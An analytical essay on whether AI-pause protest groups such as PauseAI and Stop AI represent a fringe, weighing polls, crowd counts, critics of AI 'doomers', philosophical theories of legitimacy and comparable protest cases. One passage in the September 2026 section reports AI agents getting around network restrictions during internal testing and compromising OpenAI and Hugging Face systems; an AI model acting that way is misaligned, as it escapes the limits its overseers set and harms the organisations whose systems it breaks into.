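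Social Change Lab came closer to these conditions than any march does. In March 2026 it had 3,467 British adults read about the harms of AI and then offered them a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Most of the signers had presumably never protested against AI, so their not protesting did not mean they were content. But they had just read about those harms, and regulation is a much milder demand than a pause.

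Knowledge of the danger has also spread. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026, which got more than 150 million views in two days, may have been the first such warning to reach the mainstream. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. Viewing the post does not imply agreeing with it, but since September 2026 it has been harder to argue that people do not protest because they have not heard of the danger. The absence of wider protest since then is therefore better evidence of acceptance than it was in 2023.

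### A narrow community and its donors

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, blames the fear of extinction on "a small set of extravagantly funded AI Doomers" and a credulous press. She says ordinary people worry about jobs, education and the economy, while doomers believe AI might end humanity and usually give a probability that it will. The main donors she names are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In Fortune (2025), she ties this money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

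Greenwood (2026) ridicules the same community in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood asks readers to imagine a country that neglects ordinary drone safety and pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood still wants regulation, but wants it to be dull and written by experienced engineers who study realistic accidents.

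The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, but it is relevant to whether the public shares it, and some evidence supports Weiss-Blatt on that point. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In Social Change Lab's trial, extinction scored 14 on a scale of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental harm. These results concern what moves people to act, and people may believe a warning without acting on it. Still, the results are awkward for a movement that has mostly led with extinction.

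David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. But her newsletter, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, summarized a study under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". If the warnings didn't worry the public, they can hardly have created its distrust. Sacks could reply that the donors now also pay for messages about jobs and children. But people have their own reasons to worry about both, so someone would have to show that the donors' money caused the distrust.

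The criticism also fits some groups better than others. It fits PauseAI fairly well, since its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. Stop AI treats the donors' circle as an enemy. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic. Irreplaceable came out of unions and climate groups. Transformer's reporter expected everyone at the London march in February 2026 to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the people the reporter asked had not been following it.

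A cause's narrow origin is weak evidence of how far it may spread. In the 1830s the American campaign against slavery relied heavily on religious minorities and on the fortune of two merchants, Arthur and Lewis Tappan. But most narrow movements stay narrow, and this example does not strengthen their case.

Weiss-Blatt's objection to enforcement is harder to answer. A global halt needs inspectors, and she points to a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence. The paper lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying, including polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring what users type into AI systems. Listing these methods does not amount to planning to use them all, and PauseAI models its own proposal on nuclear inspection. But people who tell a pollster they want a pause have probably not thought about how anyone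 would enforce it, and some might change their minds if they did.

### Opponents of the companies who reject the extinction argument

In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Kat Tenbarge (2026), a journalist who covers online abuse and other harms of AI, calls apocalyptic announcements a proven way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation, "based on literally nothing". Meanwhile, Tenbarge writes, other people suffer from AI's pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that tech executives' warnings in September 2026 came just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing across party lines.

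Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were already doing. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and the companies look indispensable. Several executives signed the pause letter of March 2023 while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warning caused her push to weaken the Act.

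Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, thinks executives' apocalyptic predictions about jobs were partly meant to impress Wall Street but ended up turning the public against them. Political spending suggests that at least some AI companies now see the extinction argument as a threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and others have attacked the AI safety community as "doomers" whose regulations would favor Anthropic. Extinction talk could still help one company at its rivals' expense, but it is hard to see how a march to halt all of them serves the industry.

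There is also some evidence that discussing existential risk does not distract people from immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. However, legislators' time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern, and the experiments do not show how legislators divide that time.

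Unlike Tenbarge, Evan Greer, the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that nobody should trust the industry's billionaires but that people should take seriously their warning that the technology is dangerous (*don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026)). Tenbarge and Lennard would count as opponents of the AI companies in any survey, yet they reject PauseAI's main reason for marching. So the extinction argument could be a fringe view even if opposition to the companies is not.

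### What the skeptics should expect to find

The skeptics' view therefore has two versions. The broad version is that the public is content with frontier AI, and the narrow version is only that few people share the protesters' reasons. A poll that found widespread anger about jobs would count against the broad version but not the narrow one. Most of the predictions below follow from both.

| Evidence | What the fringe view predicts | What would count against it |
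|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Protests stay small even after warnings of extinction reach a mass audience | Turnout rises with awareness and approaches that of other national causes |
| Composition | Most participants come from technology, AI safety or effective altruism | Unions, churches and people with no link to AI bring large numbers of their own |
| Polls | Few people mention extinction unprompted, and support for a pause falls when a question states its costs | Support holds up when the question mentions lost benefits, enforcement and competition with China |

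Low turnout alone doesn't show that the protesters are a fringe, because Olson would also predict it if many people shared their view. A local vote, a petition at the door or a union that organizes the day would make it easier to take part. These should draw in many of the people who stay home if their reason is that one more marcher makes no difference, but should change very little if they stay home because they don't mind.

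## The view that a few objectors can put legitimacy in question

On one view, a few objectors with good enough reasons could put the legitimacy of frontier AI companies in question even if everyone else were content. Activists who say the public has turned against frontier AI and skeptics who call them a fringe are both arguing about numbers. On this view, the number of objectors determines whether the public has withdrawn its acceptance, but whether the developers' right to proceed is open to dispute depends on how good the objectors' reasons are. The main arguments for this view come from the philosophers Philip Pettit and T. M. Scanlon. Neither was writing about AI protests, and their arguments support some of the protesters' demands much better than others.

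### Pettit and the right to challenge

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argues that democracy should make governments act on public reasons, the considerations that people accept in common as relevant to policy. Many people instead think of democracy as a way for a people to carry out its collective will. If it were only that, a small protest would count for very little. Elections help make governments act on public reasons, because politicians who want votes look for policies that those reasons support. But elections do not stop a majority from serving itself at others' expense, or insiders with money or office from secretly influencing decisions.

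Pettit therefore thinks that people must also be able to contest decisions after politicians have made them. Anyone who believes that a decision does not serve the common interest should be able to challenge it "with some prospect of success". He compares citizens to newspaper editors, who can send back articles that others have written. Editors influence even the articles they leave alone, because writers anticipate their objections. Similarly, a government that expects a challenge will be more careful.

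A complaint counts only if it gives a public reason, which others must recognize as reasonable. People can give such a reason by saying that a policy threatens everybody's prosperity, or that it would make life hard for people who are poor or live in rural areas. They have not given one if they oppose the policy because it takes an advantage away from their own group or offends an ideal that others do not share. The claim that AI could kill everyone is the right kind of reason, since almost everyone thinks human survival is relevant to policy. Whether the claim is true still has to be judged, and Pettit would have this done by courts, tribunals and ombudsmen that are independent of the politicians whose decision is being challenged.

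These arguments concern governments, and an AI company is not one. One could argue that a company able to expose a whole population to a risk of death has the kind of power that Pettit wants people to control. A more cautious argument is that the objectors are challenging the governments that let the companies carry on. This is easier to defend, but it fits lobbying Congress better than sitting in Anthropic's doorway.

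### Scanlon and the single objector

Scanlon's theory is about right and wrong in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject, supposing everyone was informed, free from pressure and looking for terms that all could accept. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together, so if one person would lose her life, it makes no difference how many others would gain a slightly better search engine.

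On this view, how many people object, or march, doesn't matter. If one person could reasonably reject a rule that lets companies risk her life, the rule fails whether she protests with a million others or stays at home.

Under Scanlon's test, a person cannot reasonably object to a rule if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily than the rule burdens her. This is a problem for using the test to argue for a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building advanced AI now gives everyone a 5 percent chance of dying because of it, while a ten-year pause would raise one cancer patient's overall chance of an early death by 30 percentage points. The patient then has a stronger objection to the pause than any healthy person has to building AI now, and the test does not allow healthy people to combine their objections.

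That result depends on comparing people's prospects in advance. If we instead compare the losses people might end up suffering, both the patient and a victim of AI could lose their lives, and neither objection clearly defeats the other. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes the disagreement over which comparison to make as deep. Under either comparison, a test that protects a single objector from the majority must also protect a single patient from the protesters.

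The protesters have a better argument if they object to how the companies impose the risk. Scanlon allows people to reject a rule because it treats them with disrespect, even if it harms them in no other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass would be objectionable even to someone who would prefer that nobody did. Similarly, someone could reject a rule that lets a company decide alone whether to gamble with her life, even if the gamble were a good one. The obvious alternative is to make the company justify the risk to a public body first. That might delay the patient's cure a little, but far less than a ten-year pause would. Scanlon's test therefore supports a demand for a hearing more than a demand for a pause, and gives very little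 support to the permanent ban that Stop AI wants.

### A balloon flight in northern Sweden

In 2021 a small number of objectors prevailed over a research project at Harvard. The Keutsch Group's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was designed to study particles that might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The group planned to fly a balloon in June from the Esrange space center in Kiruna, in northern Sweden. This flight would have tested only the equipment's steering, power and communications, without releasing particles. A later, localized test would have injected particles into the upper atmosphere, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*.

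In late February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* summarizes their two main complaints, that the technology carried a risk of catastrophe and that nobody had consulted the Saami people or Swedish society at large. The summary does not mention how many people agreed.

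About a month later the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight in agreement with Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS sun blocking test flight postponed* (2021) attributed the decision to pressure from the Council. The corporation mentioned conversations with geoengineering experts, interested parties and the advisory committee, so the letter may not have been the only cause. The researchers agreed to suspend all test flights in Sweden until the committee had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people. Harvard cancelled the whole project three years later, in March 2024. C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022) credits the Council with having "effectively stopped" the experiment in Sweden. That is fair for the flight, but the three-year gap makes it harder to credit the letter with ending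 the project.

The complaints in the letter closely resemble those of the AI protesters. Both object to research into a technology that could affect the whole planet, done without asking its inhabitants. An important difference is that the Council could send its complaint to an independent committee. Before the letter arrived, the Keutsch Group had asked this committee to review the flight and promised not to go ahead without its approval. This arrangement is close to what Pettit recommends, although the committee could only advise Harvard's management.

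### The telescope on Mauna Kea

The dispute over the Thirty Meter Telescope, a $1.4 billion observatory planned for a Hawaiian mountain that many Native Hawaiians hold sacred, was longer and more confrontational. Caron (2015), in *Mauna Kea and the awakening of the lahui*, described the protests as possibly the largest mobilization of Hawaiian activists in decades. In December 2015 the Hawaii Supreme Court struck down the telescope's permit because the state board had approved it before hearing the objectors' case. After a full hearing the board issued a new permit, which the court upheld in October 2018. When construction was due to begin in July 2019, protesters blocked the road to the summit. A month later the state had made no visible progress in getting crews and heavy equipment up the mountain, according to Civil Beat's *Strong support for TMT but little love for Ige* (2019).

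Even so, most people in Hawaii wanted the telescope. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Civil Beat and the telescope project all commissioned polls on the question. The project's results appeared in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald and in a press release, TMT (2020).

| Date of poll | Commissioned by | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to January 2016 | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | 67% | 27% |
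| July 2016 (Hawaii Island only) | Telescope project | 60% | 31% |
| March 2018 | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | 77% | 15% |
| August 2019 | Civil Beat | 64% | 31% |
| March 2020 | Telescope project | 61% | 32% |

The project has a stake in the results, but its polls agree fairly well with those of the news organizations. A claim during the blockade that the people of Hawaii had withdrawn their acceptance would have been false.

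The protesters may not have spoken for most Native Hawaiians. West Hawaii Today reported that Native Hawaiian support for the telescope rose from 39 percent to 72 percent in the two years before March 2018. The size of the increase is doubtful, because each poll included relatively few Native Hawaiians and the two polls were conducted by different firms. But the blockade began more than a year after the second poll, in which most of the Native Hawaiians surveyed favored the telescope.

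The two sides then failed to address each other's arguments. The project publicized its 2020 poll as proof that the community wanted the telescope. Andre Perez, a protest leader, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the only poll that mattered was the thousands of people who would go on resisting. The poll showed that the protesters were a minority, but that does not answer a complaint about how the state treats a minority. Perez's reply showed that the protesters were determined, not that they were right.

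### Where the objectors' weight came from

The protesters on Mauna Kea could appeal to ancestral ties. Pettit's rule need not exclude this appeal, even though most people in Hawaii do not believe the mountain is sacred. Caron describes the mountain as a symbol of a larger struggle for self-determination, and a Hawaiian can put that complaint in terms an unbeliever would recognize. The state was again disposing of land over the objections of people whose ancestors had lost control of it. In Scanlon's terms, the burden falls on particular people and repeats an old disrespect, so even someone who wants the telescope can see why those people deserve an answer.

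Ancestral ties explain less in the balloon case. In a later petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, the Saami Council called human control of the atmosphere completely foreign to its people. But the catastrophe it feared would not have been confined to northern Scandinavia, and the test itself would not have troubled the people living under it very much. The Keutsch Group pointed out that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019. The location mattered mainly because somebody could say no to a test in Kiruna. Villagers in Peru would have had the same complaint about dimming the sun, but Harvard probably would not have waited for their answer.

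The power to obstruct best explains why construction stopped on Mauna Kea, since protesters were blocking the road that heavy equipment needed. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in mining. If a company has a social license whenever nobody stops its work, the license depends less on what people think than on whether they are able and willing to stop it. Poor or divided communities then cannot withdraw the license, however strongly they object. A community with the same grievance as the Hawaiians but no road to block would have had an equally good case and probably lost.

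Protesters' success in stopping a project is therefore poor evidence that they were entitled to stop it. Objectors also do not always need force. The Saami Council blocked no roads, and it succeeded partly because the researchers had already agreed to let other people review their plans.

### Standing when everyone is exposed

AI protesters have no ancestral ties to what they are protesting against, and they do not live anywhere especially dangerous. If a superintelligence escaped human control, a person outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco would be in no more danger than a person in Nairobi. Stop the AI Race has asked San Francisco to declare an emergency, but the city's only special connection to this risk is that AI companies have offices there.

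The protesters may have a right to a hearing even though everyone shares the risk they object to. On Scanlon's view, a risk to one person's life is no less serious because eight billion others face it too, and Pettit counts harm to society as a whole among the reasons that anyone may raise. American federal courts usually decline to hear plaintiffs whose injury everybody shares, and leave such grievances to elected politicians. That may be sensible for courts, but it would be a strange moral rule, because a company could then avoid accountability by putting the whole population at risk.

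The protesters therefore have standing, but so does everybody else, including the cancer patient and people who are happy for the work to continue. The protesters lack the authority to speak for others. The Saami Council represents a people, so its agreement to a balloon flight would have counted as agreement on their behalf. If Dario Amodei had met Guido Reichstadter during his fast and persuaded him that Anthropic should carry on, their agreement would not have bound anyone else.

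Some people have special claims against AI companies, such as an illustrator whose work a company used without permission or a family living next to a noisy data center. These claims entitle them to an answer about copyright or noise, but not to a greater say over superintelligence.

An AI company cannot bargain with everyone it may be endangering, so it would be more suitable to answer them through a body that represents them all. Pettit recommends James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which perhaps 300 people chosen at random study a question and discuss it before giving their opinions. Pull the Plug's proposed citizens' assemblies are similar, except that their decisions would be legally binding. Britain held a public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003 for much the same purpose. The protesters might well lose in such a forum, but the people who decided against them would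 have heard their reasons, unlike the people counted in an ordinary poll or a sales figure.

### Who can revoke a social license

Activists often say that a company has lost its social license, but researchers who study mining have never agreed on who may grant or revoke one. Stuart and colleagues find no settled answer to whose acceptance counts, how much agreement is necessary, or how to weigh one group's opinion against another's. They also report that the word "license" is disputed, because it suggests that a single community either grants or withholds permission.

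The uncertainty often favors the companies. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the mining industry took up the idea of a social license to respond to opposition and keep itself viable. They complain that it has not helped companies regain the confidence of the people affected by mines, and want the industry to be less defensive and work with those people. Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022), in *Countering corporate power through social control*, describe how companies can influence who speaks for a community, preferring people they consider "mature" and leaving out their critics. If opponents announce that the license is gone, the company can call them unrepresentative, and no institution has the authority to say who is right.

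Some executives dislike the idea anyway. Haines and colleagues recount that Australian business leaders, some of whom called the term "politically correct nonsense", had it removed from proposed guidelines for listed companies. The leaders may have feared that activists would use the term against them.

An AI company could dismiss Stop AI in this way, and it would be right that the group is unrepresentative. Stop AI could reply that the company doesn't represent anyone either. Neither point shows whether the public accepts frontier AI. The protesters would have a stronger case if, instead of claiming to have revoked anything, they said only that they had raised an objection nobody had properly answered. They don't need to be representative to say that, and other people can check it.

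### Whether a minority gets a veto

The most common objection to this approach is that it would let any minority stop anything. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that the idea of a social license threatens the rule of law, because opponents of a project can treat a lawful approval as worthless until they are satisfied. The telescope looks like a clear example, since protesters on a road kept it from being built even though a court had upheld its permit and most voters wanted it.

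Pettit himself takes a related warning from Olson. The better lobby often wins disputes over airports and prisons, because the few people a project badly harms can organize more easily than the many it helps a little. A minority can therefore be well organized without having a good case.

The usual reply is that a challenge creates a duty to answer but not a duty to stop. Neither Scanlon nor Pettit gives objectors a veto. Scanlon's objector must give way if the alternatives are worse for someone else, and Pettit's challenger may lose in front of a tribunal. Pettit later proposed a "tough-luck test". According to a lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025), people have no reason to resent a decision that goes against them if the system forced the government to consider and balance rival claims, including theirs. They can then attribute their defeat to bad luck.

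This reply is correct, but it requires more of AI companies than they might expect. A duty to answer objections would be useless if a company could fulfil it by posting reassurances on its website. Pettit insists on "some prospect of success", so someone independent must be able to hear the objection and order the company to stop. Most challenges would fail, but the company would take them seriously because it could lose.

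It is harder to decide what should happen while the argument is going on. Harvard could suspend a balloon flight with little harm to anyone. Requiring AI companies to suspend frontier development until they had answered every serious objection would in effect give the protesters a veto, because they would get their pause by asking for it and new objections could prolong it indefinitely. But if the companies may continue in the meantime, and the danger is as great as the protesters believe, the answer could come too late.

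Courts face a similar problem when someone asks for an injunction before a trial. A judge considers how strong the case looks and whether the harm would be irreversible, and may order a halt without deciding who is right. The same approach would suit AI, with an independent body that lets most work continue but halts a step if the objection to it looks strong and the step could not be undone. PauseAI's proposal to make large training runs depend on an agency's approval is stricter, because no run above its limit could start without permission. Stop AI's proposal does not fit this approach, because it requires the agency's members to have made up their minds beforehand.

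A duty to answer also has to end at some point. In 2015 the telescope's opponents could say that the state had approved it without hearing them, and the court agreed. By 2019 they had been heard and had lost, so the tough-luck test supports that year's blockade much less. Many of them would reply that the state of Hawaii should not be judging the matter at all, because they also dispute its authority over the land.

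Most AI protesters cannot make that reply. By asking governments for a treaty, PauseAI already treats them as entitled to decide. If Congress held proper hearings on a pause and rejected it for stated reasons, PauseAI could still say Congress was wrong about the danger, but it could not say American lawmakers had refused to consider a pause.

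## How many people take part

PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London on November 21, 2026, drew at most about 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, says only that hundreds marched. The group's British branch held its first protest in 2023, when two people stood outside Google DeepMind's London office. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, names them as Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. As of mid-2025, the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*.

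American protests have been smaller. Michaël Trazzi called the San Francisco march that his group, Stop the AI Race, held in March 2026 "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", and Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200. The group returned to OpenAI on November 14, the date Pause IA had set for its march in Paris, to ask the American and Chinese presidents for a treaty. About 150 people came, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news agency AFP. On September 17, the television station KTVU found only about two dozen protesters at Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco.

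The table separates organizers' figures from those in press reports. The separation is imperfect, because reporters often repeat an organizer's estimate without saying so.

| Date | Protest | Organizers' figure | Figure in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, PauseAI UK's first | 2 (Miller, quoted by Foot) | – |
| Before mid-2025 | London, PauseAI UK's largest until then | Fewer than 50 (Miller) | – |
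| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | – | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| February 28, 2026 | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
| March 21, 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | – | Nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| April 2026 | Washington, PauseAI US | Almost 100 (De Simone) | – |
| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce | – | About two dozen (KTVU) |
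| October 20, 2026 | San Francisco, Irreplaceable's walkout | – | About two dozen (KQED) |
| November 14, 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | – | About 150 (Skai.gr) |
| November 21, 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | – | Around 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) |
| December 5, 2026 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | – | Hundreds (Mills) |

### How reliable the counts are

Estimates of the same crowd can differ widely. PauseAI said more than 300 people marched in London on February 28, 2026. Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly after the march. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched with Pull the Plug wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports.

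Miller says his group tries to record the largest number of people present at any one time, which leaves out anyone who has already left or not yet arrived. The February march was the first too big for anyone to see all at once, so he calls his own figure of 300 "highly uncertain".

It is also unclear whom to count as a supporter of a pause. Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug each supplied about half of the February march, but many people supported both, so he thinks 150 is a slightly low count for PauseAI. The December march is harder to interpret. Pull the Plug's sign-up page lists complaints about data centers, surveillance and stolen copyright, but includes no call for a pause. Some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but others may have come mainly because of the climate.

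The 1,000 figure for November 21 is best treated as an upper limit. Mills does not say who counted, and gives the number alongside PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest, so it may well be the organizers' estimate. Anadolu reported "hundreds," which could mean 300 or 900.

Organizers sometimes advertise the number of places instead of the number of people. PauseAI promoted its protests of October 21, 2023, in seven places across six countries, as the largest AI safety protest to date (*Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*). The number of places is very weak evidence of turnout, since a protest in one of those years could consist of two people. If all 50 sites of Irreplaceable's walkout had drawn two dozen people, as OpenAI's San Francisco office did, about 1,200 would have taken part in a country of roughly 340 million. San Francisco may not have been typical, though, and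 the walkout was on a Tuesday, when many sympathizers would have had to miss work to attend.

### Members, volunteers and sign-ups

Membership figures also depend on what counts as a member. An undated PauseAI planning page lists more than 100 volunteers and more than 2,000 members of its Discord server, an online chat group that anyone can join in a minute. If both figures are roughly right, about one member in 20 was volunteering.

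PauseAI UK reported that in June 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. PauseAI's supporters at the February march can't have outnumbered these regulars by much. Most people at large marches usually do nothing else for the cause, but PauseAI had hardly begun to attract such people.

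The number of chapters can be even more misleading. PauseAI has groups in more than 14 countries, but until mid-2025 Miller largely ran the British chapter by himself, even though London has more PauseAI members than any other city. About 60 volunteers from around the world attended PauseAI's first international training conference, held in London in June 2025.

Turnout depends heavily on how much work the organizers do. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which Miller attributes to having been busy at the time. The group spends about £100,000 a year, and in June 2026 it had only enough money to last until the end of that month. Miller gave it a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society, or about 50 percent if it could employ ten people. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that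 groups like this have received far too little money compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

These are fundraising arguments, and people raising money have a reason to say they lack it. If they are right, however, turnout is a poor measure of public opinion. It may be low because an organizer is tired, or double because the group has hired a second staff member.

Sign-ups are a separate measure from attendance. They include people who register for a particular march and people who only give the campaign an email address or sign a petition. PauseAI UK's protest registrations have grown in much the same way as attendance. Joining the campaign is a much weaker commitment, because it does not require anyone to show up at a set time and place.

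### The surge of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..."

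Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other insiders' replies over the next two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and estimated the risk at more than 10 percent. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, insisted that the fear was real and offered to give up his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

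People were also hearing about AI agents that had broken into companies' computers. According to Anadolu Ajansı, agents got around network restrictions during internal testing at OpenAI in July and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Foot reported that by September 18, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The figure presumably comes from the group itself. Miller told Foot that the movement had grown steadily for three years, and "then suddenly last week it has all completely changed." PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street that week. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday. Foot's report includes photographs of the protesters but no count.

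### Whether the new recruits marched

"Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000. Even if 1,000 people marched in London on November 21 and all had signed up in September, only one recruit in 20 would have turned out. The real share must be lower, since some of the marchers had been involved for years. But Foot does not say what the recruits had signed up to do or where they lived, and someone in Aberdeen could hardly be expected to spend a day traveling to London and back.

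A better test compares turnout at the November march with what it would have been without the surge. Miller estimated in June that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a march of 300 people in February would grow to about 700 by late November. A crowd of 1,000 would be about 300 more than expected, and a crowd of 700 would show no effect from the surge.

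However, the February march was joint, and Anadolu Ajansı names only PauseAI UK as the organizer in November. If PauseAI's own share in February was 150, the same calculation predicts about 360 people, and a crowd of 1,000 would be nearly three times that. Miller warned readers not to take the seven months literally, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the September recruits did march in London, probably hundreds rather than thousands.

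Turnout did not grow in this way in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. About two dozen people came to the protest at Dreamforce, nine days after Coxon resigned. That protest was on a Thursday, and Irreplaceable's walkout the following month was also on a working day, so the fairest comparison is between Stop the AI Race's two Saturday marches. Nearly 200 people came in March, before the surge, and about 150 came in November, after it.

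Turnout in San Francisco stayed low despite the warnings, as skeptics predicted. The London protests fit that prediction less clearly because turnout apparently rose with awareness, but it remained far below that of marches regularly held in London for other causes.

The difference may be due to PauseAI UK having prepared for new members. It had recently launched an online system for giving volunteers tasks, and had planned since the spring to hold a march at least twice as large as February's. If that is the reason, San Francisco also had recruits who would have marched if someone had organized them. It is equally possible that most of the new recruits lived in Britain.

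### Why insiders achieved what the marches had not

PauseAI UK gained about 100 regulars from three years of protests, and then tens of thousands of sign-ups in under two weeks from a few posts by AI researchers. The hacking incidents may also have contributed, but the one at OpenAI happened in July, and Miller says the change came in the week Coxon resigned.

Miller had already written in June that progress in AI would do more for his group's growth than its own attempts to persuade people, and he called the AI companies its "most effective marketing tool". He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that more people reach that point as the technology improves. In Kuran's theory of revolutions, people join once enough others have joined, so one march should lead to a bigger one. The events of September fit Miller's explanation better,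 though the new evidence that week was testimony about AI rather than an improvement in AI itself.

PauseAI did little to bring about the surge in sign-ups, so the sign-ups are more informative about the public than the marches are. If it had recruited these people through months of leafleting, the numbers would mostly measure its skill at leafleting. As it is, they are better evidence of how people react when they learn that AI researchers fear for everyone's lives. Many of the recruits cannot have knowingly accepted that risk beforehand, because they had only just heard of it or begun to believe it.

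Their objection may not last, however. Someone who joined because Coxon seemed trustworthy may lose interest if other insiders are reassuring, or when the story leaves the news. The recruits are also a small minority of those who heard the warning. Zeteo shows one of Coxon's posts with 24.1 million views and 119,000 likes. On September 10, a member of the public started a Resistbot petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, which cites the warning. It had 645 signatures toward its next goal of 1,000. Few people may have come across this petition, but it shows that millions of views do not automatically produce signatures.

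The small earlier marches may still have helped, because without them there might have been no organization for people to join when they became frightened in September. PauseAI was an obvious choice because its demand was clear from its name and its website was easy to find.

### The 3.5 percent figure

A march of 1,000 people is about 0.0015 percent of Britain's population, or one person in 67,000. The nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco were about one in every 1.7 million Americans. Even 20,000 sign-ups, if they all came from Britain, would be 0.03 percent of the population.

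Activists often compare numbers like these with 3.5 percent, a figure from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later noticed that none of these campaigns failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at the campaign's peak. Extinction Rebellion adopted the figure as a target.

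In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population would be about 2.4 million people. If PauseAI UK drew 1,000 people in November and its turnout kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that number in about six and a half years. But there is no good reason to think AI protesters need that many people to win, or that having that many would be enough.

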